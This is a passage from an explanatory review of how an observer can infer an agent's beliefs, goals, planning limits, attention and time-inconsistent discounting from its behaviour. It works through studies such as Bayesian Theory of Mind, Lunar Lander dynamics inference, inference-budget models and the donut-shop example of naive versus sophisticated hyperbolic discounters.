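The movement cues almost tied with the full model on beliefs, at 0.77 against 0.78. The cues had an advantage, because Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to people's ratings in the first experiment and 48 in the second, whereas the full model had the same structure in both. The cues' predictions of belief also fell mostly into two clusters, with little variation inside each. Still, such a close result is weak evidence that people work out what a walker believed by simulating his planning. The cart experiment is better evidence, because the cues did much worse there.

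The correlation of 0.91 for likes mainly reflects differences between broad types of scenario. There were seven types, such as "checks the far spot, then returns", and people's ratings of what the walker liked hardly varied within a type. With scenario type controlled for, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with those ratings (0.07).

The experiments measured agreement with human judgement. They could not test whether inferred beliefs were correct, because the animated walkers had no real beliefs. Before the analysis, Baker and colleagues removed five scenarios in which no combination of belief and desire made the path rational. They suggest that people may plan well when walking to food but badly in other settings, and that observers may wrongly expect good planning in those settings too.

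### Why beliefs and goals trade off

Suppose an agent loses 2 units of utility by travelling to a shop that may be closed. If p is the probability the agent gives to the shop being open, and v is the utility of getting in, the trip is worthwhile when p × v is more than 2. An agent that is 90 per cent sure the shop is open and values getting in at 2.5 expects to gain 2.25, before subtracting the 2 for the trip. So does an agent that is only 25 per cent sure but values getting in at 9. Both have the same reason to go, so the visit gives an observer no evidence about which of the two agents made it.

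Take an observer who considers two values of p and two of v, and thinks all four combinations equally likely at first. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, one visit changes their probabilities from 25 per cent each to these:

| | Shop is worth 2.5 | Shop is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is 25% sure it is open | 9% | 24% |
| Agent is 90% sure it is open | 24% | 43% |

The observer's estimates of the belief and the goal are now linked. Adding up the bottom row gives a 67 per cent chance that the agent was confident. If the observer learns that the shop is worth only 2.5 to the agent, this rises to 74 per cent, because a weak desire explains the trip better when the belief is strong. If the shop is worth 9, the chance falls to 64 per cent. An observer who estimated the two separately would lose this link.

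Observing more choices of the same kind can rule out only some of the combinations. Suppose the agent faces this choice on many days, always with the same belief, and goes on 56 per cent of them. The observer can eventually rule out the top left combination, which predicts visits on 20 per cent of days, and the bottom right one, which predicts visits on nearly all of them. But the other two both predict 56 per cent, so they remain equally likely however long the observer watches.

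Assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate removes the ambiguity, but it can give the wrong answer. If the shop is in fact open 90 per cent of the time, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that the shop is worth 2.5 to the agent. But if the agent thought the chance was only 25 per cent, the shop is actually worth 9 to the agent.

People use background knowledge to narrow down what someone might believe and want. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably thought it was open. He might instead have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he tried anyway, which would be more plausible if he had come at midnight on a Saturday. If he had come after hours with a book due the next day, he might have known the library was closed and just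 wanted to use the returns box.

### Evidence that separates belief from value

The observer can break the tie by finding a situation in which the belief and the value lead to different actions.

If the agent walked past the shop that morning and saw the lights on, the observer can work out what the agent believed from what the agent saw, and then infer from the visit how much the agent values the shop. This is why the food-truck model needs the walker's line of sight.

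An observer can infer the value directly from choices with known odds. An agent that can see that the door is open, and walks there at a cost of 6, must value the shop at more than 6 (unless the trip was a random mistake). Choices made after the agent finds the shop closed are similarly informative, because its old belief no longer affects them. Suppose a second shop, which the agent knows is open, sells the same goods at a further cost of 4. An agent that values them at 9 should go on, and one that values them at 2.5 should go home. With the same noise as before, going home would raise the probability of the lower value from 50 to 99 per cent. Going on would raise the probability of the higher value only to about 84 per cent, since agents that should go home sometimes go on by mistake.

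An observer can also learn from an agent's efforts to get information. Suppose the agent can phone the shop before setting out. Phoning can avoid a wasted trip, which is worth 0.2 on average to the agent that is 90 per cent sure (0.1 × 2) and 1.5 to the one that is 25 per cent sure (0.75 × 2). If making the call reduces an agent's utility by 0.5, only the less certain agent should phone. Phoning therefore helps the observer tell the two agents apart, even though they were equally likely to visit.

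Without such evidence, the problem is general. Rawat and Rust show that a policy does not determine the discount factor, the rewards and the agent's beliefs about where its actions lead when all three are unknown together, because there are far more unknowns than facts. By their count, a problem with 10 states and 3 actions has 321 unknowns, while a complete description of the policy supplies only 20 numbers. Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities.

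The opposite approach is to fix the reward and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. An observer can reasonably assume that the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the server's choices at each score then reveal their beliefs, which may be wrong, about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

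Wu and colleagues recovered beliefs and rewards together, but with a lot of help. Their simulated forager overestimated how quickly food appears and disappears. Two steps after emptying the first box, it put the chance that the box held food at 34 per cent, when the correct estimate was 27 per cent. Opening a box reduced its reward by 0.3, and finding food added 1. If it ignored the colours and looked only one step ahead, it would therefore open the box too soon, and an observer who assumed it knew the true rates would underestimate how much it disliked opening boxes.

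The method recovered the forager's costs and its mistaken beliefs about rates from 5,000 time steps of data. The observer knew the structure of the task, the value of food and everything the forager had sensed. The forager also planned in the way the model assumed, which real animals may not do.

### Wrong ideas about how things work

The tennis players have beliefs about the effects of their actions, whereas the student has beliefs about where things are. Mistakes about effects can mislead an observer just as badly as mistakes about location. If a player fires a thruster expecting to drift 2 metres but drifts 4, an observer who assumes the player understands the controls will conclude that the player wanted to drift 4 metres.

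Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, infer what a person thinks the controls do. They call this the person's *internal dynamics model*, T, and use it to calculate the value of each action as the person sees it:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by assuming that they correctly predict the effects of their actions. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with known goals and infer what each person believes their actions will do. They look for the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable, assuming the person is noisily rational, meaning more likely to choose actions that they expect to lead to more valuable states. With those beliefs fixed, the observer can infer what the same person wants in new tasks.

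A single training task isn't enough to infer what someone believes each button does. If they are always trying to reach the same target, any sequence of buttons could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to it. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in all of them. Another safeguard is to assume that people expect only results that some real action could produce, as when someone mixes up two buttons.

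Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with badly wrong beliefs about the controls in a grid world. The method estimated these beliefs more accurately with more training tasks, and inverse reinforcement learning recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimates. It failed to learn the rewards when it assumed that users understood the controls. Estimating the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

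Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The internal model that best explained their actions was of a slower game than the real one, in which those actions would have worked better.

A program then used this model to help the players. Each time someone pressed a control, it worked out where they expected the craft to go and took the action that would actually bring the craft closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

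It is less clear whether the method found what the players believed. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make the game easier whatever the players believed about gravity. Their true internal models are unknown, so nobody could check the estimates against them. The estimated models also had at most seven adjustable parameters in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues point out that the players may have fully understood the game but planned with a simplified version of it, because the real one took too much computation. Players who misunderstood the game would behave the same way.

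### Agents that are still learning

The Lunar Lander method assumes that a player's beliefs stay fixed while the observer collects data. But many agents learn as they go, and some are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommender system that treats the early choices as informed will misjudge this viewer's tastes.

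In the paper's set-up, the learner sees the rewards of its own actions, but the observer sees only states and actions. The paper proves results for two kinds of learner.

A *no-regret learner* may behave in any way, as long as its average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. For example, its total loss might grow with the square root of time, reaching 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so that its average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

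An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by assuming, at each step, that the learner's last action was the best one, and copying it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and f(T) is the most the learner can lose in T steps, an observer who does this loses at most 1 + f(T). When there are several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state and loses at most the number of states plus f(T).

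But no method is guaranteed to recover the full reward function of such a learner. Suppose one viewer values thrillers at 1 and everything else at 0, while another likes all genres equally. Both can watch only thrillers and have no regret. If they do, their behaviour is identical, so any observer must be wrong about at least one of them at every step. To learn how much someone likes the alternatives, the observer needs to see them choose the alternatives sometimes.

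This happens with a *Boltzmann learner*, which chooses by noisy rationality using its current estimate of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this estimate approaches the truth fast enough for its average error to shrink to zero. The observer then counts how often the learner has taken each action and works back through the noisy rationality formula:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × (ln(frequency of a) − average of ln(frequency) over all actions) + constant

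Suppose a viewer makes 50 random choices, then chooses thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent. With β = 1, the true difference in value between thrillers and westerns is 1.79. An observer who estimates this difference from the choice frequencies would typically get about 0.77 after 100 choices, because half of them were uninformed, and about 1.66 after 1,000.

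Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method's average error also shrinks towards zero. If the learner's total error grows no faster than √T and the frequencies of all actions stay well above zero, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, at about √(T log T). A similar guarantee holds with several states, but it gives less weight to errors in states that the learner rarely visits. It remains a conjecture that an observer is also guaranteed to find a Boltzmann learner's best action at a comparable rate.

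In both methods, the observer waits until the learner is no longer ignorant, rather than estimating what the learner believes at any particular time. This fails if the learner stays ignorant, for example because the viewer saw one bad western at the start and never tried another. The Boltzmann result also requires the observer to know β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not realistically describe bounded human reasoning.

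### Observers trained from data

All the observers so far use a handwritten model of the agent. A neural network can instead learn to predict agents from examples. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known early case, ToMnet, which was trained on simulated agents in simple grid worlds. The network's weights capture what the agents have in common. For each new agent, the network also computes a numerical summary from a few observations of that agent's behaviour.

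Some of these agents could see only part of their world. ToMnet learned to predict their behaviour even when they acted on false beliefs, without being given those beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind* reports that it passed a version of the Sally and Anne test. With further training, it could also output an agent's beliefs. But the summaries it forms by default can mix beliefs with desires, so a researcher cannot simply change a belief and see how the prediction changes.

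Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that estimates an agent's preferences and beliefs separately. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. The network's input is ten of the pedestrian's past trips, five recent ones and the start of the current trip. A pedestrian who used to visit a café but has lately avoided it may think it has closed. The network estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then uses these estimates and the current path to predict the destination.

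The network predicted destinations fairly well. On combinations of false beliefs absent from its training, it picked the right place out of 24 in 34 per cent of cases after seeing half the trip, the same share as a hand-built Bayesian observer with a nearly exact model of how the pedestrians walk. After the whole trip, the network was right in 52 per cent of cases and the Bayesian observer in 94 per cent.

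The network was much worse at identifying false beliefs. It correctly classified places as believed open or closed 76 per cent of the time, but most places are believed open. If the simulator's eight patterns of belief are equally common, calling every place open would be right at least 82 per cent of the time. Doering and colleagues therefore put more weight on the F1 score for places believed closed, which combines the share of such places that the network finds with the share of its "closed" labels that are right. The network scored 33 per cent, compared with zero for calling every place open and about 20 to 31 per cent for calling every place closed, so it had learned only a little about what agents believed.

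It also made little use of the beliefs it inferred. A version without belief estimates predicted destinations almost as well. The researchers then changed the estimates by hand halfway through a trip. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences raised the probability of the new kind of destination by 13 to 34 percentage points. Changing the estimated beliefs so that the pedestrian thought their actual destination was closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. The probability should have dropped to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed.

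False beliefs were rare in the training data, and the network identified them better when the simulator generated more examples. The network also learned from the simulator's record of what every pedestrian believed, and no such record exists for real people. Doering and colleagues suggest looking for substitutes, such as data on travellers who change their route only after a public announcement that a service has stopped. The date of the announcement would indicate roughly when their beliefs changed.

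## How can an observer model an agent that cannot plan far ahead?

An agent with correct beliefs can still choose badly if it cannot work out where its actions lead. Noisy rationality models such agents poorly because the chance of a mistake depends on how much worse an action is than the best one, regardless of how hard that is to work out. For example, if a win in chess counts the same whenever it comes, the formula makes a player as likely to overlook a mate in one as a mate in nine.

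### A short-sighted agent in a maze

Suppose an agent enters a maze with a red exit worth 10, six steps away, and a blue exit worth 4, two steps away. It looks only three steps ahead, so it sees only the blue exit and takes it. In a second maze both exits are two steps away, and the agent takes the red one.

If walking carries no penalty, the exits differ in value by 6 in both mazes, so noisy rationality gives the agent the same chance of choosing red in each. An observer who sees both mazes equally often does best by treating the exits as equally good, which gives each choice a probability of 50 per cent. If the observer sees only the first maze, they will conclude that the agent prefers blue.

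An observer does better by also allowing for the possibility that the agent plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose the agent looks either three or six steps ahead and prefers one of the two exits, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the time it heads for the best exit it has found.

| Agent | Chance of taking blue in the first maze | Chance of taking red in the second maze | Probability after both choices |
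|---|---|---|---|
| Looks 3 steps ahead, prefers red | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Looks 6 steps ahead, prefers red | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Looks 3 steps ahead, prefers blue | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Looks 6 steps ahead, prefers blue | 90% | 10% | 8% |

Impatience could also explain the two choices. If each step of delay reduces an exit's value by a quarter, then at the start of the first maze red is worth 1.78 and blue 2.25, while in the second red is worth 5.63 and blue still 2.25. To tell an impatient agent from a short-sighted one, the observer can make the distant exit more valuable. An impatient agent will switch to red once its value before discounting reaches 13, but an agent that looks only three steps ahead will ignore it even at 1,000. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no constant discount rate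 can reproduce a cut-off, because it gives every future step some weight, however small.

Another test keeps the distances the same and makes the search harder. If the red exit is six steps away along a corridor with no forks, the agent finds it after examining six positions. If the path is a maze that forks at every step, there are 126 positions within six steps (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64). An agent that can examine only 20 positions, nearest first, will find the exit in the corridor but not in the maze. An agent that was only impatient would make the same choice in both, because the best route is equally long.

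### Treating the budget as unknown

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use a similar pair of mazes to show what noisy rationality misses. In their own model, the observer infers how much computation the agent does along with what it wants:

P(a | s) = Σₙ P(n) × P(a | s, R, n)

Here n is the agent's *inference budget*, the amount of computation it does before acting, and P(n) is the probability that it has that budget on a given occasion. The observer never sees n, so the formula averages over its possible values. The observer looks for the reward function and budget probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. Agents with the same reward function can have different budgets, as when chess players all want to win but some search further ahead than others.

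Jacob and colleagues evaluate the formula without running the agent's planning method separately for every possible budget. They use *anytime algorithms*, which improve their answer step by step and have one ready whenever they stop. For example, a search to depth 20 passes through depths 1 to 19. An observer who records the agent's preferred action at each depth gets all 20 predictions from 20 steps of search, whereas separate runs would take 210 steps (1 + 2 + … + 20).

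The first test used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, judged each position by its distance from the exits, ignoring walls, and tended to move towards the best position. The budget model predicted 44 per cent of their moves in new situations, compared with 20 per cent for noisy rationality. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while noisy rationality showed no significant difference between the agents.

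Those were ideal conditions, because the budget model itself had generated the agents' moves. The test shows that an observer can recover budgets when the model is right. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to the estimated rewards of the exits, but they do not report how close those estimates were to the true rewards. (The agents also moved partly at random, which no observer could have predicted.)

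The other two tests used human data. In a colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is an even better example of purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning about the other player. The model inferred from nearly 47,000 rounds of play that speakers reasoned about the listener only when the colours were hardest to tell apart, and that the least successful players never did. But it identified the speaker's colour no better than the rival models, including one with no reasoning about the listener. All the models scored between 82.7 and 84.0 per cent.

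In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The model predicted 44.2 per cent of the moves people made in online games, against 43.6 per cent for a version in which everyone had the same budget and 42.1 per cent for one without search. These gains are tiny, but the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. This suggests that the budgets measure something real, although it may not be search alone. The model assumed that all players judge positions equally well, so a strong player's better judgement could show up as a larger budget.

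### Agents that plan, act and plan again

The agents in the maze searched afresh before every move. People often make a plan, follow it for a while and then think again, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this into their model. Each time the agent needs a plan, it draws a random budget, the number of situations it will examine. It tends to examine the ones that look promising:

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−(cost of reaching s + estimated distance from s to the goal) / T)

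A larger T makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it examined. It plans again when it finishes that plan or when something unexpected happens. In the main tests, the average budget is 38 situations.

If an observer models chance as affecting the agent's planning rather than each step, one bad plan can explain a long detour. An observer who assumes noisy rationality might give each wrong step a probability of 20 per cent. Ten wrong steps in a row would then have a probability of about one in ten million, so almost any other goal would seem more likely than the true one. If the observer instead assumes that the agent makes a bad plan one time in 20 and follows it, the whole detour has a probability of 5 per cent.

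One test was a puzzle in which an agent wants one of three gems. Locked doors block the way to some of them, and each key opens only one door. In one case the agent set off for the blue gem with too few keys and had to go back for another. When it turned back, people's guesses switched to the blue gem, and so did the replanning model's. The noisy rationality model still favoured the yellow gem, because under that model an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps by accident. Over ten cases, six with detours or failures, the replanning model's correlation with people's guesses was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for noisy rationality, but only eight people took part.

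Replanning also reduces the observer's computation. The standard method has to find good actions throughout the puzzle, for every possible goal, before it can interpret any move. The observer in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent acts beyond the plan's end, and it replaces guesses that no longer fit the agent's actions.

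Three quarters of the way through the gem puzzle, the replanning model ranked the right goal first in 74 per cent of cases. The standard method did so in 33 per cent, no better than chance, because its calculations had not converged. When the researchers gave the standard method advance information about which situations would come up, it reached 80 per cent. After a quarter of the puzzle, however, it was still far behind, at 44 per cent against 74. In a task with 20 possible goals, the standard method with this information was ahead throughout. Much of the replanning model's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from needing less computation. When the replanning model was tested on the moves of five human players, it ranked the right gem first in 79 per cent of cases three quarters of the way through.

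### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Besides planning short-sightedly, the replanning agent in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) can make two other kinds of mistake. At each step, it has a small chance of confusing its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and a small chance of accidentally doing something it had not planned.

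In two experiments, people watched animations of agents making these mistakes and judged what the agents wanted. The first experiment showed 18 people the gem puzzle, and the second showed 27 people an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one gem animation, the agent used a key on the first of two doors protecting the red gem and then could not open the second. People recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, even though it could no longer reach that gem. Under noisy rationality, the inferred goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. When another agent spelled "paer", people decided that it meant "pear". Under noisy rationality, the more likely goal was "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

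Across all the animations, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 for gems and 0.86 for words, higher than that of any rival model. Alanqary and colleagues also removed one kind of mistake at a time from the model. In the gem puzzle, versions without bad plans did much worse on animations that contained bad plans, and the version without slips did much worse on those that contained slips.

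Models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model on slips in the gem puzzle. Noisy rationality also did well on bad plans in the word task, probably because the agents had to undo only one or two moves. An observer who sees only brief detours may therefore be able to treat them as noise and still infer the agent's goal almost as well.

People could infer the goal without identifying a mistake. When the researchers asked about the last two animations, 81 per cent of participants noticed a mistake in the gem puzzle and 70 per cent noticed one in the word task, where they correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time.

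### Agents that overlook things

A driver can plan several moves ahead and still crash because she paid no attention to a patch of ice. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, the agent first chooses which objects to think about and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability that it uses a particular simplified picture C is:

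P(C | s) ∝ exp(value of acting on C − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

The first term is the plan's actual reward, including the results of anything the driver overlooked. The second is the effort of keeping objects in mind. The bias covers habits of attention, such as those of a driver from southern California who has rarely encountered ice.

Suppose that noticing a patch of ice would raise the driver's expected reward by 8. Adding an object to the picture subtracts 1, so without a bias the net benefit is 7 and she notices the ice more than 99 per cent of the time. With a bias of −10 against ice, the total is −3 and she notices it only 5 per cent of the time. If overlooking the ice would lower her expected reward by 100, the total with the same bias is 89 and she almost always notices it.

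The observer looks for the biases that make the driver's movements most likely. Biases about dangerous objects are hard to detect, because the danger makes the driver pay attention anyway. With 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid, Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone.

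They also tested whether an observer could explain a driver's behaviour by its rewards instead of its attention. A simulated driver with a bias against noticing ice drove over two icy patches between cones about equally often. The observer knew the driver's real rewards. It could add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, and could adjust the discount rate and two kinds of random error. None of the combinations tested reproduced the behaviour. The best one produced a more erratic driver that sometimes failed to reach its destination and mostly avoided the second patch.

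A different reward function might still do better, since the observer had very few bonuses to work with. One that merely encoded the driver's habits, as in Rawat and Rust's extreme case, would match how often the driver made each move.

The method also recovered biases in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The 215 drivers studied were again simulated. Each made 80 trips, about 12 minutes of driving in total, while the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Each driver kept one simplified picture for a whole trip, and the observer knew each driver's rewards. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested the method on human drivers or inferred rewards and attention together.

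### Foresight that changes with the situation

People do not always look equally far ahead. Someone crossing a road may think only about the next lane when a car is close, and plan the rest of the route when the road is clear. In the model of Kim and colleagues, foresight depends on the situation:

P(a | s) = Σₕ P(h | s) × P(a | s, h)

This has the same form as the inference budget formula, except that the probability of each depth h now depends on the state s. During training, the program first learns one reward function for each participant, together with several policies that all use it. Each policy adds up the expected rewards for a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. The program then learns which policies best match the participant's choices in each situation.

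Kim and colleagues applied this to 52 people in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a simulated motorway task. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched the person's, in parts of the task not used for training.

| Model | Road crossing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
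| Depth varies between attempts at the task | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The variable-foresight model predicted better than the other models that learn a reward function. The most informative comparison is with the model whose planning depth varies only between attempts, because the two use the same policies and have the same number of adjustable parameters. Plain imitation still predicted best, as one might expect, since it only copies choices.

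The better predictions came with only modest changes to the inferred goals. The rewards inferred by the standard model and the variable one had an average correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the motorway. Two training runs of the same model agreed only slightly better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing task and 0.83 to 0.88 on the motorway. Kim and colleagues do not treat either set of rewards as what people truly want.

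It is also unclear how well the inferred depth measures foresight. A policy with perfect estimates of later rewards would choose the same actions at any depth, so depth matters only because the estimates contain errors. Near other vehicles, the model shifted towards shallower policies in the crossing task and deeper ones on the motorway. Each person's motorway shift varied a lot in size between training runs, with a reliability of only 0.17 to 0.28.

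The links with personality are mixed. On the motorway, more impulsive people had larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.42 after the researchers adjusted for task scores. The correlation in the crossing task was weaker and not statistically significant. People whose depth varied less were more anxious, but this link was no longer significant after the same adjustment. As a more direct test, Kim and colleagues suggest putting people under time pressure and checking whether the inferred depth changes.

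### Are such errors a sensible use of limited thought?

The approaches so far take the agent's budget as given. The *resource-rational* view also tries to explain why an agent stops thinking when it does. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) argues that many apparent errors result from making the best use of limited time and computing power. It builds on *bounded optimality*, an idea from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better.

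Suppose the earlier agent, which knows of a blue exit worth 4, also knows that a red exit worth 10 is somewhere six steps away. Finding the red exit would gain it 6. In the forking maze, it would have to examine all 126 positions within six steps, 112 more than the 14 within three steps. If examining each position takes time and effort worth 0.1, the extra search takes effort worth 11.2, which is more than the gain, so the agent should settle for blue. In the corridor, it needs to examine only three more positions, which takes effort worth 0.3, so it should look further. The theory therefore predicts when the agent will be short-sighted, which a fixed budget does not.

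Forgetting can have similar effects. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated an agent that sees an object in one room and has to walk to the matching object elsewhere. If the agent has a 40 per cent chance of forgetting at each step, it looks at the object for longer before leaving. At 70 per cent, it goes back to check, and with no memory it skips the room and guesses. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the agent liked the room. Zhu and colleagues allowed for forgetting and recovered the rate of memory loss from at most 100 steps of behaviour, but only in simulations and with the task's rewards known.

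The main objection is that an observer who can freely choose the penalty for searching can make almost any behaviour look like the best use of limited resources. For example, the agent is right to stop after three steps if the penalty is 0.1 per position searched. At 0.05, stopping is a mistake, because the total penalty for the extra search is only 5.6.

The cost that the observer assumes also affects which goals it infers. If the agent is resource-rational and stops after three steps, a cost of 0.1 implies that the red exit is worth less than 15.2 to it, and a cost of 0.05 implies that the exit is worth less than 9.6. Different combinations of costs and goals can therefore explain the same behavior, as can different combinations of beliefs and goals.

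Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) complain in a commentary that Lieder and Griffiths's approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so explanations of different abilities often have nothing in common. *The Bayesian boom*, a review of an earlier debate, describes a similar criticism from 2012, when Bowers and Davis argued that models of the mind as a rational reasoner have so many adjustable parts that they can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

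The same freedom exists in more general methods. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, describe a framework that penalises the agent for processing information, for example when it departs from its default action or revises its beliefs. They acknowledge that the modeller decides which penalties to include, and the data determine only their size. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe behaviour in terms people can understand, but the fitted penalties are weaker evidence that the agent is really subject to them.

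Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mental processes could produce any given behaviour. They think that assuming people use their resources efficiently can narrow the possibilities, provided that the assumed limits are realistic. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, defends a version of this strategy in which the modeller starts with the optimal model, uses its wrong predictions to identify a limit such as poor memory, works out the best behaviour under that limit, and compares it with people's behaviour again.

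This discipline helps, but if the observer assumed a limit to explain some behaviour, that behaviour is little evidence that the limit exists. The observer needs separate evidence, such as a memory test or a change in the time available. The chess results provide some, because the clock limits how long players can think, and the inferred budgets were larger in slower games. If a player has plenty of time and keeps making the same mistake, a limited budget is a less convincing explanation.

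## How can an observer recognise a systematic bias?

To recognise a bias, an observer must know which choices it produces that a consistent agent would not make. In *hyperbolic discounting*, the best-studied example, a reward loses value steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. A common formula divides the reward by 1 + k × delay, where k is the strength of the discounting.

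Suppose k = 1 and the delay is in days. To this agent, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so it takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so it prefers the $110 when the payments are a month away. Its preference changes nine days before the first payment, when both are worth 10.

An agent that discounts at a constant rate never reverses its preference between two rewards when both are delayed by the same amount. If each day of delay multiplies value by γ, an agent choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110 × γ. Delaying both rewards by 30 days shrinks both values by the same factor, so the preference stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that constant-rate discounting, also called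 exponential discounting, is the only kind that rules out such reversals. An observer can therefore test for this bias by offering the same pair of rewards at a short delay and at a long one. Seeing the agent take $100 today is not enough, since a consistent but very impatient agent would do the same.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

What a hyperbolic discounter does over several steps also depends on whether it foresees its own change of mind. A *naive* agent assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does now. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices correctly. Evans and colleagues describe both with one recursion:

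EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

EU is the expected utility of taking action a in state s, and d is how far in the future the agent imagines doing so. The two agents differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. The naive agent predicts it using a delay of d + 1, so it assumes it will value tomorrow's options as it does today. The sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, the delay that will apply when it chooses a′. When either agent acts, d is 0.

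Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

The naive agent joins and then goes home without exercising, while the sophisticated agent predicts that it would do this and never joins. (Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* agent, which sticks to its first plan and exercises.) The naive agent's bias is easier to recognise, because a consistent agent would pay for an unused membership only by accident or because it enjoyed joining. The sophisticated agent makes no visible mistake here and behaves just like someone who does not care about fitness.

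### A detour around a donut shop

A sophisticated agent reveals its bias when it goes out of its way to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues compare two diners on a small street grid. One takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. The other reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. An identical donut shop was closer to the starting point, so a simple preference for donuts doesn't explain the first diner's route.

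Suppose that both diners value a donut at 6 and a meal at the café at 11, that k = 1 for each step of delay, and that walking itself does not reduce these values.

| Plan | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the short route | 9 | 1.10 |
| Café by the long route | 11 | 0.92 |
| Nearer donut shop | 6 | 0.86 |
| Donut shop on the short route | 7 | 0.75 |

The naive diner chooses the first plan. When the diner is one step from the donut shop, the donut is worth 3 and the café, three steps away, is worth 2.75, so the diner gives in. The sophisticated diner foresees that the short route would end at the donut shop, for a value of 0.75, and takes the long route. If there were no long route, this diner would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

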